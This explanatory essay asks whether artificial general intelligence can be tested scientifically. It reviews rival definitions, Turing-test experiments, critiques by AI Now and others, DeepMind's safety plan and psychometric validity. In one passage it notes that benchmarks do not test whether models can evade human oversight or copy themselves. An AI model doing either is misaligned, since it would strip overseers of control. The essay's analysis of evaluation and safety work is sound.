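# Can artificial general intelligence be evaluated scientifically?

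## What does AGI mean, and what is in dispute about testing it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system with broad, roughly human-level ability, but researchers dispute every more precise definition. Several AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have made AGI a stated goal, and in September 2026 senior people in the industry said it had arrived. Critics doubt that anyone could confirm or refute such an announcement. Some, including researchers at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, think the concept is too ill-defined to test scientifically. Others think a test is possible but that it is too early to run one.

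### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland. The paper warned that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could set off a new arms race. Gubrud defined advanced AGI as systems that match or exceed the human brain "in complexity and speed" and can reason with general knowledge. They did not have to be conscious, but they had to be able to replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation, such as running a mine, piloting an airplane or planning a battle.

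The phrase reached AI researchers by another route. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful AI and wanted a less provocative title than "Real AI". He emailed friends, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, dates this to 2001 and adds that Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel passed over the rival term "strong AI" partly because the philosopher John Searle had already used it for a different idea, to do with whether a programmed computer really has a mind. He liked the echo of the "g factor", the common factor that psychologists infer from the fact that people who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do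 well on others. He also acknowledged the term's weak points, since no real system will ever be totally general and nobody has a clear idea of what "intelligence" means.

The researchers who adopted the term AGI were criticizing their own field. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explained in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that they were reacting to projects such as Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, and wanted to return to the original aim of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, took the term as an insult to everyone else in the field, and points out that work on narrow goals such as games later helped the whole field.

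Companies then adopted the term, and OpenAI wrote it into its charter in 2018. Early descriptions of AGI included physical work. In the "coffee test", often attributed to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine has to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. As robotics fell behind, many in the field narrowed the idea to what a person can do at a computer. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* describes a further narrowing to the economically valuable part of that. OpenAI now gives the term less weight than before in the principles it published in April 2026, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

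### Five definitions and what they measure

Five definitions recur in arguments about testing:

- Economic work: OpenAI, in its charter, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".
- Learning: François Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills.
- Breadth and level together: Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, grade systems by how many kinds of task they can do and how well, and reserve "Competent AGI" for those that match at least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks.
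- Resemblance to an educated person: Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, reserve the term for a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult".
- Profit: a 2023 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly put AGI at the point where OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion for its earliest investors, a report that the software developer Simon Willison quotes from the news site The Information.

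A system could satisfy one of these definitions and fail another. A single very popular product might earn $100 billion while being good at only one thing. A system that needed immense training to do every existing job would meet OpenAI's definition, but Chollet would rate it poorly if it was slow to learn a job it hadn't been trained for. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude specialised economic know-how because they want to describe human-level AI, not a machine that could run an economy. Morris and colleagues object to definitions that depend on actual economic effect, because law or public opinion could keep a capable system out of use without changing its abilities.

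Definitions of AGI also differ in which people they compare AI with. Morris and colleagues compare a system with adults who already have the relevant skill, so for English writing they count only literate, fluent English speakers. Hendrycks and colleagues use the range of abilities of one well-educated adult. A definition collected in *Stop treating \`AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) requires a system to do better than the smartest humans at all cognitive skills. Whether a report that AI is "better than humans" is true can therefore depend on which humans it was compared with.

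Much of the dispute concerns two properties, generality and performance. Generality is how many kinds of task a system can do, and performance is how well it does them. A pocket calculator has superhuman performance but almost no generality. The first large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, would attempt nearly anything but did much of it badly. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks generality is the defining property of AGI, so he considers those early models AGI. Morris and colleagues reply that a system must also perform reliably.

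Musser gathered opinions like these in September 2026, two weeks after OpenAI released its model Astra, for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Joscha Bach, another pioneer of the AGI movement, raised an objection about learning, telling Musser that a truly intelligent system would not have to read the whole internet first. Goertzel had been using Astra and found that it did only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. The three could hold these views and still agree about Astra's test scores.

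*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) works through such a case more formally. It tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, Aguilera Briones found that the claim held only if task performance was the measure. It failed under Morris's, Hendrycks's and Chollet's definitions, and could not be settled under the economic definition without evidence that the systems were replacing workers. This was one researcher's scoring of a deliberately simplified claim, and the systems have improved a great deal since, so the verdicts may well have changed. But they differed on the same evidence, and better systems will not by themselves make the definitions measure the same thing.

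### Turing's game

Psychologists call intelligence a construct, meaning a property that people can't observe directly and have to infer from performance. Reading ability is another. To study a construct, a researcher needs an operational definition, which is a procedure for deciding whether, or how far, something has the property. For reading ability, the procedure might be to give someone a page to read and ask ten questions about it. AI developers usually measure and compare their systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

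In 1950, Alan Turing proposed the field's most famous operational definition of thinking, or intelligence. He thought the question of whether machines can think was too unclear to answer, so he replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine, each trying to convince the interrogator that it is the human. The machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably pick out the person. Interrogators may ask whatever they like, so the game is not a benchmark in the strict sense. Turing counted on that freedom to let them probe "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour".

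For decades no machine came close to passing the Turing test. Then Jones and Bergen ran a public version online, reported in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), in which OpenAI's GPT-4 passed in 49.7% of games, against 66% for real people. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), they ran the three-party game that Turing described, with 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. In each round, an interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes and then chose the one who seemed human. The analysis covered 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

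The systems were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s included to check whether interrogators were paying attention. Some of the language models received only a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others were also told to adopt the persona of a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang, writes very short messages and does not know much about the world. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human. Random guessing would produce 50%.

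| System | Students | Prolific workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Judges in both groups picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human more often than they picked the real person, by more than chance can explain. It passed by Turing's criterion, and so did LLaMa, though less decisively. Almost nobody concluded that AGI had arrived, and the data support that restraint.

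Interrogators rarely tested intelligence. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked questions that tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Their most common reasons for a verdict concerned style, such as a typo or a turn of phrase. One of the reasons that most often led to a correct verdict was that the witness did not know something an AI would know, so a machine could lose by knowing too much. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, a far less capable system. GPT-4.5's score doubled when the experimenters gave it a teenager's manner, which did not improve its reasoning.

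Jones and Bergen think surface style alone cannot explain the models' success, because in the three-party game a machine has to seem more human than an actual person. That is a fair defence of the result as evidence of humanlike conversation. But they also conclude that the game tests humanlikeness rather than testing intelligence directly, and that no single test could settle whether a machine is intelligent. Turing also left much of the procedure unspecified, including who the interrogators should be and what they stand to gain by judging well. LLaMa's results differed by twenty points between students and Prolific workers, which suggests that such choices matter. Morris and colleagues had already rejected the game as a criterion for AGI in 2023 because it often shows how easy people are to fool.

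So a clear procedure, a definite number and a replication in a second group of people were not enough, because nothing linked the procedure to the construct it was meant to measure. Any proposed test of AGI needs that link.

### Three different claims

People who say that AGI cannot be tested may mean any of three things, and they often confuse them. One is that AGI is undefined. Many definitions exist, but none has authority over the others, so "AGI has arrived" has no agreed meaning. The obvious remedy is to pick one definition and state it, as Hendrycks and colleagues do. Aguilera Briones doubts that this will be enough, because the term expresses praise as well as description, and companies, scientists and regulators have different interests in where the threshold falls. On this view, more evidence will not settle the dispute as the science matures, and the practical question is who gets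 to set and revise the threshold. Microsoft and OpenAI's contract raised such a question until April 2026, when they removed the AGI condition from their revenue-sharing terms, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that follows Microsoft.

A second claim is that AGI is untestable in principle, even if everyone agreed on a definition. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, told Scientific American that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". Different problems call for different abilities, and the abilities can conflict. For example, young children learn fast and flexibly, and for related reasons plan badly. If Gopnik is right, there is nothing for a test of general intelligence to measure. Goertzel partly agrees, but thinks that some systems can still be more general than others, in which case a test could measure how general a system is.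 The claim also arises when people use "AGI" to mean a machine with a mind or consciousness, because researchers have no accepted way to detect consciousness in a machine. Morris and colleagues therefore define AGI by what a system can do, which makes testing possible but leaves out what some people meant by the term.

The third claim, that AGI cannot be tested yet, is much weaker, and many test builders accept it. Morris and colleagues wrote that nobody could classify systems unambiguously on their scale without a standard set of tasks, which did not exist. In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues still judged existing benchmarks insufficient. They found large gaps in the coverage of learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking). They also noted that many good benchmarks are public, so the answers may be in a model's training data. Money and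 work could fix these faults if there is a definable, measurable property for better tests to capture.

The scientific case against testing AGI involves all three claims, and evidence on one may not affect the others. For example, a better benchmark would not answer Gopnik's objection, and agreeing on a definition would not create the missing benchmarks.

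## Why do researchers at AI Now and other critics say AGI cannot be tested scientifically?

In April 2025 Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at AI Now, told TechCrunch that AGI is too ill-defined to be "rigorously evaluated scientifically", a remark the AI Now Institute repeats on its website. TechCrunch had asked her about a long paper on AGI safety that Google DeepMind had just published. In that remark, Khlaaf objects to the lack of a clear definition and does not say whether it is too early to test. A better benchmark would not meet her objection, because she doubts that anyone has said clearly enough what it should measure.

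### How DeepMind planned for AGI without a test

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out how DeepMind plans to stop advanced AI from doing harm that would significantly damage humanity. They describe the systems they have in mind using a level from Morris and colleagues' scale, "Exceptional AGI", which is well above "Competent AGI". An AI at this level matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on "a wide range of non-physical tasks". They use the level only "for illustrative purposes" because, they say, different harms depend on different capabilities, so no single level of ability marks the point at which AI becomes dangerous.

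*Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), the blog post that accompanied the paper, described AGI as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". All four people who wrote the post had also worked on the paper. A system as good as an ordinary person at most mental tasks would meet the post's definition but fall far short of the top 1% of skilled adults, the level used in the paper. This is a strong example for Khlaaf's argument, because the meaning of AGI changed between two documents that one company released together.

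For most risks, Shah and colleagues prefer to "observe and mitigate", which means releasing a technology in stages, watching for harm and then fixing the cause. They plan ahead for AGI, even though it is loosely described, because that approach fails when the first accident could be a catastrophe. Developers then face an "evidence dilemma" because they have to prepare before they have clear evidence that the dangerous capability will exist, and precautions based on thin evidence are more likely to be useless or counterproductive. Shah and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as a precedent. Its scientists worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere and had to rule this out by theoretical analysis, since they could not safely test it. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030, so they concentrate on safeguards that developers could add quickly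 to current systems. They put off risks that depend on abilities nobody can yet foresee, including those of superintelligence.

The tests in DeepMind's plan measure something much narrower than AGI, and they don't require anyone to decide whether a model is AGI. DeepMind's staff first work out how a malicious user might cause severe harm, for example with a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and which AI abilities that user would need. They then build tasks that require those abilities and set a score that would signal danger. If a model scores below that threshold, the company can argue that the model is not capable enough to cause the harm. If it scores above, the company restricts access, protects the model from theft and has a team try to break the safeguards.

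### AI Now's argument

Khlaaf's remark is a single sentence. The AI Now Institute gave a fuller argument in a 2025 chapter on AGI, in a passage headed "If AGI Were Here, How Would We Even Know?" Set out as premises, it runs roughly as follows:

1. A scientific test needs an agreed account of the thing it tests for. (AI Now relies on this without stating it.)
2. Companies and researchers agree neither on what AGI is nor on when to expect it.
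3. The metrics on offer are mostly "narrow, vague, and self-serving benchmarks". Companies point to tests such as Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, which pose clear, closed-ended questions.
4. Success on closed-ended questions is a poor proxy for what the companies promise, such as a cure for cancer or a solution to climate change.
5. So nobody could tell from the existing tests whether AGI had arrived.

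AI Now employs Khlaaf and published the Brian Merchant report that the chapter relies on for its history of the term. The chapter cites the other critics, who include the linguist Emily Bender, the political scientist Henry Farrell, and Thomas Wolf, the chief science officer of the AI company Hugging Face. Wolf complained that current tests reward systems for acting like obedient students when they should reward them for challenging their own training data. His complaint is somewhat weaker now that AI systems have proved long-open mathematical conjectures, as they did in 2026. The chapter also quotes a group of researchers from universities and industry, including Laura Weidinger and Deborah Raji, who think the field focuses too much on "coarse-grained claims of general intelligence" and too little on performance in real use.

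The weakest part of the argument is its unstated premise that scientists must agree on a definition before they can test for AGI. Scientists often work without an agreed definition, provided that each states the one they are using. Two economists can draw the poverty line in different places and both correctly count the people below it. A researcher could likewise adopt the definition of Morris and colleagues, build a test for it and report an honest result. The disagreement causes harm when a company announces "AGI" without saying which definition its system meets, and the public assumes the most impressive one.

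AI Now gives little support for the word "self-serving". Its footnote cites a news story about Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of the following year. An executive's bold forecast is not evidence of whether the benchmarks favor the companies that quote them. The charge of narrowness is better founded, because an exam with short, checkable answers leaves out work such as choosing a research question or managing a project. Whether scores on such an exam can still support broader conclusions depends on construct validity, the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the property in question.

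AI Now compares the benchmarks with corporate promises such as curing cancer, which is not part of any common definition of AGI. The bar for "Competent AGI", for example, is the median skilled adult, who has not cured cancer. Comparing benchmarks with promises is fair when a company uses AGI to justify enormous spending, but a benchmark that fails to measure what companies promise might still measure a more modest definition. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, suggested a measure closer to the promises when he said the real benchmark was the world economy growing at 10%. That number would be hard to fake, though it is open to the objection that Morris and colleagues make to any economic criterion.

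The lack of agreement about what AGI means supports the claim that it is undefined, and poor benchmarks support the claim that nobody can test for it yet. None of these premises shows that a test is impossible in principle.

### What the surveyed researchers were asked

To support its case, AI Now also cites two survey figures from a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 24 experienced researchers examined 17 topics for the report between summer 2024 and spring 2025, and 475 people answered an accompanying survey. Of the respondents, 67% were academics and 53% were in North America.

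The AI Now Institute reports that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches to AI, by using more data and computing power, was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The question covered all current approaches, so it was broader than the common summary that "language models won't become AGI".

The other question was about neural networks, programs that learn their behavior from examples and underlie today's large models. AI Now says that 84% of respondents called the architectures behind large models "insufficient to achieve AGI". But in RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025), the figure refers to "relying solely on neural networks", and Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* also describes the question as whether neural networks alone would be enough. AI Now's wording omits this restriction, so readers could miss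 that the 84% would include researchers who expected success from combining neural networks with symbolic AI, which follows explicit logical rules. According to RTInsights, more than 60% of respondents thought that human-level reasoning needed such a combination.

The percentages may also be based on fewer than 475 answers, because AAAI (2025) let people choose which themes to respond to. Only 31% chose the theme of AI with a physical body, and AAAI warned that those respondents were self-selected.

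Both questions asked respondents to predict which methods would lead to AGI, not whether anyone could recognize it. Respondents needed some idea of what AGI is to make that prediction, which creates a problem for AI Now. If AGI has no shared meaning, the 76% who chose the same answer may each have pictured a different machine. If it has enough shared meaning for their skepticism to count as evidence, the term is less empty than the chapter suggests. AI Now's citation of Bender and Farrell has the same problem, because a person needs a fairly definite idea of intelligence to claim that large models cannot be intelligent as humans or even bumblebees are. AI Now could reply that current methods fall short on any reasonable definition. That is coherent, but it is a forecast about the technology of early 2025 and gives no reason to think AGI cannot be tested.

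### Testing a system that is meant for everything

Safety engineers have a more specific reason to want a definition. To assess a machine, they usually start by writing down what it is for and the conditions in which it will run. They then work out what could go wrong in those conditions and test the machine under them. For example, an elevator has a maximum load, so an inspector can put that load in it, and somewhat more, and see whether the brakes hold.

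Statistical testing depends on the same first step. If a system completes 300 tasks without failing, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1% (the rule of thumb is 3 divided by the number of trials). But this holds only if the 300 tasks were a random sample of the tasks the system will meet in use. If nobody can say what those tasks are, nobody can draw that sample, and the result shows only how the system did on the 300 tasks it was given.

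Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argued in 2024 that AGI cannot be tested scientifically. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* summarizes their point that engineers can hardly test a system under "standard operating conditions" if its makers advertise it as "a universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment". Choosing benchmarks more carefully would not solve this problem, because it comes from the goal of building a universal system.

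Shah and colleagues run into the same problem when they propose that developers write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. One possible argument is that training gave the system the right goals, but they concede that it is unclear how anyone could show that the training covered enough of the situations the system might meet later. Another is that developers understand the finished model so well that nobody needs to check every possible input, but Shah and colleagues say that researchers are far from understanding a model that well.

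For now, they get around the problem by defining the harm and leaving the uses open. A tester can show that a model cannot help with a particular kind of cyberattack without listing everything else people might do with it. This works only while models lack the dangerous ability, and Shah and colleagues expect that arguments from inability may soon stop applying.

Morris and colleagues offer a different solution by modeling their levels of AGI on the levels of driving automation. The lower levels of automated driving apply only in particular conditions, such as a highway in good weather. At the highest level, a car must be able to drive everywhere a competent human driver could. Human drivers set the limits, so "everywhere" has a usable meaning. AGI definitions that refer to skilled adults similarly use human ability to limit the range of mental work. The comparison is imperfect because everyone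 knows roughly what driving involves, but nobody has a comparable list of cognitive tasks.

Gebru and Torres's safety objection also gives a strong reason to distrust a safety certificate for a system that does everything, but a weaker reason to distrust a score for its general ability. An inspector who certifies a system has to worry about rare, disastrous failures. A psychologist who estimates general ability can accept many failures because the score is an average over many tasks, although whoever calculates it still has to decide which tasks to include.

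### False consensus and bad science

Borhane Blili-Hamelin and 15 co-authors wrote *Stop treating \`AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, from which AI Now took the phrase "supercharging bad science". They describe six "traps" that make it harder for researchers to choose good goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse. Two of the traps directly concern testing.

They call the first the "illusion of consensus". When people keep using the same term, they come to assume that they mean the same thing by it, and they stop asking what the goal is. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do not object to a concept being contested. They cite work arguing that disagreement over the meaning of privacy helps, because people can adapt the idea as technology and society change. Fairness has several mathematical definitions that cannot all hold at once, and researchers who study it know that they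 have to choose. The illusion arises when nobody mentions the choice. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues credit Morris and colleagues with avoiding it by openly discussing how definitions of AGI differ.

The "bad science" trap has three parts. The first is underspecification. If a researcher never precisely defines "understanding" or "imagination", no result can refute the claim that a model has it. For example, the critics cite a team that treated a model's ability to link objects with a wider visual scene as evidence of "imagination", without asking whether this was what people mean by the word.

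The second part is a confusion between science and engineering. Many machine-learning papers present a tool and its benchmark score. This can be a useful engineering result, but often the paper does not state a hypothesis or say what outcome would have counted against one. The authors can then treat a high score as evidence for whatever they wish to conclude.

Third, researchers often present exploratory work as confirmatory. In exploratory work they look to see what they can find, while in confirmatory work they state a prediction and then test it. If someone tries a new model on dozens of tasks and then describes the best results as "signs of AGI", the work is exploratory, but readers may take the result for a successful prediction. A vague concept makes this easier, because almost any surprising ability can count as a sign of it.

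These are real faults, and a test of AGI would have to avoid them. But Blili-Hamelin and colleagues take most of their evidence from machine learning in general, where researchers who never mention AGI commit the same faults. They use examples to argue that AGI makes the problem worse, but they do not compare papers about AGI with other papers, so how much the concept is to blame remains a matter of judgment. Researchers can avoid all three faults by defining the property, stating the hypothesis and announcing the test in advance.

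The other four traps concern the choice of goals more than the measurement of results:

- "Presuming value-neutrality" means treating a definition of intelligence as purely technical when it contains a judgment about which abilities are worth having.
- The "goal lottery" means adopting a goal because of luck or incentives. Their examples include the chase for top benchmark scores and OpenAI's definition in terms of economically valuable work.
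- "Generality debt" means relying on a system's flexibility to put off decisions about what it is for.
- "Normalized exclusion" means leaving out the communities and academic fields whose knowledge would improve the goal.

Generality debt also matters for testing, because "generality" has eight meanings in machine learning by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' count. A system may be general because it does many kinds of task, can be trained for any task, copes with material it never saw in training, or accepts many kinds of input. A test for one of these properties would not show whether the system has the others. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that researchers should define a specific, measurable property before claiming that it is desirable.

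They also consider keeping AGI as a goal and defining it better. They admit that they cannot rule out success, and name Morris and colleagues as a promising attempt, but reject the approach for mostly practical reasons. They argue that a single unifying goal conflicts with the variety of goals they want, and that the cultural weight of words such as "intelligence" would encourage hype however careful the definition was. Someone could accept these reasons and still think that a carefully defined version of AGI is measurable.

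### Does it matter who profits?

The AI Now Institute considers who benefits from the attention to AGI a more urgent question than how anyone would recognize it. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments" because its promised benefits can be used to justify almost any present harm. For example, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, dismissed worries about the climate effects of data centers by arguing that people will not coordinate to solve climate change anyway and that AGI has the best chance of solving it. AGI also keeps investment flowing to the few companies that already control the data and computing power, because it always seems to be just ahead.

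AGI could still be measurable even if all of this is true. Drug companies profit from their drugs, and clinical trials can still show whether the drugs work. A financial interest does justify more scrutiny of who chose the test, who set the passing score and which results went unpublished. It may also explain why companies tolerate a vague definition, since no one can show that a company missed a goal it never clearly defined. But that wouldn't show that the definition can't be made precise.

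AI Now's own historical example also suggests that observers can judge a program with ambitions as grand as AGI's against the goals it sets for itself. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which sought broad advances in AI. The chapter describes the program as a failure even by its own terms.

Incentives are also less clear than the chapter implies. AI Now argues that warnings about human extinction help the industry by making its products seem immensely powerful. AAAI noted the same suspicion among researchers and replied that one can "reasonably wonder" whether companies gain from a story in which their technology ends humanity, though it agreed that a sense of inevitability can prevent an effective response. Critics have aims too, and AI Now wants governments to resist the industry's present course. Its argument about definitions,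 like DeepMind's, should be judged on whether it is sound.

### Using a vague idea before there is a test

Researchers often pursue goals that they cannot yet define. They study health and well-being even though people disagree about what is good for a person, and they make progress by measuring narrower things, such as blood pressure or sleep. A vague idea of general intelligence could guide research in the same way, by reminding researchers who focus on single tasks that breadth matters. Claiming that AGI has been achieved requires a much more precise definition, and Khlaaf's objection applies fully only to that claim.

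Planning for a risk can also begin before a test for it exists. The Manhattan Project comparison supports Shah and colleagues up to a point. Like the physicists, who could not wait for evidence from an explosion, people cannot wait for evidence when the first evidence might be a catastrophe. But the physicists knew exactly what event they feared and had equations to calculate it. DeepMind comes closest to that position when it tests for a specific capability, such as carrying out a serious cyberattack.

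The plan does rely on general capability at one point, though. Shah and colleagues assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities will not make large, sudden jumps as long as developers increase computing power and research effort gradually. Because of this assumption, they expect to see the more distant risks coming, so they put off dealing with them. Checking the assumption requires tracking general capability over time, and a smooth line on one narrow benchmark would not be enough. Researchers would then have to answer Khlaaf's question about what exactly is being measured, which most of the plan does not require.

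## What would a scientific test of general capability have to show?

To answer Khlaaf's objection, a researcher would have to define "general capability" and then show that a score on some test is good evidence of it. Social scientists have had the same difficulty for decades with democracy, ideology and social class, which nobody can measure directly. They have developed ways to check whether a number represents such a concept, and AI researchers have begun to borrow them.

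### From a concept to a claim

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) illustrates the difficulty of measuring a construct by comparing height with socioeconomic status. Measuring height takes a few small decisions, such as whether to include shoes. Socioeconomic status is a construct, so researchers have to infer it from something else. If they use income alone, they will rank a wealthy artist with low earnings too low. Such a mismatch can cause harm. Some American health programs chose patients for extra care by predicting what their care would cost, assuming that people with greater needs cost more. Black patients often had less access to care, so they had cost less than white patients with the same needs. Only 18% of the patients one of these models picked were Black.

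Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, break measurement into four levels, which they adapt from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. For AGI the levels might look like this:

1. The background concept is everything people mean by the term. For AGI this includes human-level thinking, fast learning, the ability to replace workers and, for some people, consciousness.
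2. The systematized concept is one explicit definition, together with an account of what someone could observe if a system met it. "At least as good as the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks" is a start, but someone still has to say which tasks count and how many make "most".
3. The measurement instrument is the actual test, including the tasks, the instructions, the scoring rules and the formula for combining results.
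4. The measurements are the scores that particular systems get.

Somebody then uses the scores to make a claim, such as "this system is AGI". Mistakes can enter at every step.

Wallach and colleagues find that people in machine learning often go straight from a broad concept to a test without defining what they want to measure, which makes it hard to know what the test measures. For example, MATH and FrontierMath are both benchmarks of mathematical reasoning, but MATH is based on the idea of problem-solving ability and FrontierMath on AI's potential contributions to mathematical research. A written definition would also let users and policymakers argue about what a test should cover without having to read its code.

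Even when a capability is well defined, a test's tasks may not match the definition. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score would not show that a model could solve the same problems with awkward numbers.

A well-designed test can still produce misleading scores if the model has seen the questions before. Branford and Kraft (2026) recount in *The Benchmark Trap* that OpenAI paid Epoch AI to create the FrontierMath benchmark, and that both kept this private until OpenAI announced its o3 model. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. This does not prove that OpenAI trained on them, but outsiders had no way to check.

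The last step, from score to claim, causes the most trouble in testing for AGI. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023), a paper on automatic scoring of text, follows the psychologist Samuel Messick, who held that researchers should validate the inferences they draw from a score, not the test itself. For example, Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a set of school word problems, generally valid as a measure of school mathematics, but they object when people treat the same scores as evidence of logical reasoning in general. Likewise, nobody can say whether a test is valid "for AGI" until someone states exactly what a high score should prove.

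### Four kinds of evidence

Construct validity, the link between a score and the property it is meant to measure, is always a matter of degree, as Jacobs and Wallach stress, so no test simply has it or lacks it. The main evidence comes in four kinds:

- Content validity is the degree to which the tasks cover the whole construct. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions against the capabilities that matter under the EU's AI Act. Of the relevant coverage, 61.6% concerned the tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned reliable performance. Not one question tested whether a model could evade human oversight or copy itself.
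- Criterion validity is the degree to which scores match or predict some outside measure that people care about. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that intelligence-style puzzles such as ARC fail here, because scores on them do not predict how well a model answers questions, summarizes text or writes code.
- Convergent validity is the degree to which a test agrees with other tests of the same construct. If two reasoning benchmarks rank 50 models in very different orders, at least one of them is probably measuring something else, or their authors mean different things by "reasoning".
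- Discriminant validity is the degree to which scores stay independent of things they should not depend on. Wallach and colleagues mention a study in which models' success at numerical reasoning depended partly on how often particular numbers appeared in their training data.

*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) gives priority to a test's predictive power, because people mostly test AI systems to find out how they will behave later. That priority seems right for safety decisions. It is harder to apply to AGI, because researchers would have to agree on an independent measure of general capability before they could check whether a test predicted it.

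Jacobs and Wallach also describe some less formal checks, including face validity (whether the results look plausible) and consequential validity (what happens when people act on the scores). Structural validity, which matters more for AGI, is whether the formula for combining results fits the way the parts of the construct relate to each other. Anyone who reports a single AGI score assumes that abilities add up. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) points out that the professional standards for psychological tests call for evidence before anyone interprets a single score that way.

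### Reliability and measurement invariance

Reliability is how consistently a test gives the same result when someone repeats it or another person scores it. Jacobs and Wallach describe an experienced New York teacher whom a statistical model rated 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teachers rarely change that fast, so the measurement was probably at fault. AI systems often give different answers to the same question on different runs, so a tester needs several runs and a margin of error.

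Graders must also agree more often than they would by chance. If two graders each mark 90% of an agent's attempts as failures at random, they will still agree 82% of the time on average (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Statisticians therefore use measures such as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means perfect agreement.

High reliability doesn't make a test valid. Caban describes an automatic grader that checks only whether an answer contains the word "Paris". It would pass an answer saying that the capital of France is Madrid, not Paris, and would make the same mistake every time.

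Measurement invariance means that a score has the same meaning in two groups, here people and machines. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, express it with a simple model of how someone answers a question:

answer = α + λ × trait + error

The trait is the hidden property, such as extraversion. λ is how strongly the question reflects that trait, α is a baseline for the question, and the error is everything else. A test is invariant if people and machines with the same amount of the trait would give the same spread of answers. If λ differs between them, a question that measures the trait well in people may measure it poorly in a model. For example, multiplying two long numbers in your head takes concentration, but a program's instant answer is not evidence that it can concentrate.

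Researchers have checked this most often with personality questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports an earlier study that gave three language models a standard questionnaire. The models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and their answers did not group into the five traits that the questionnaire finds in people. A common measure of internal consistency still looked acceptable for some of them, so a researcher who checked only that measure would have missed the problem. Sühr and colleagues add that average scores can look human by accident, because human averages are near the middle of the scale and so is the average of a model that gives every question the same answer.

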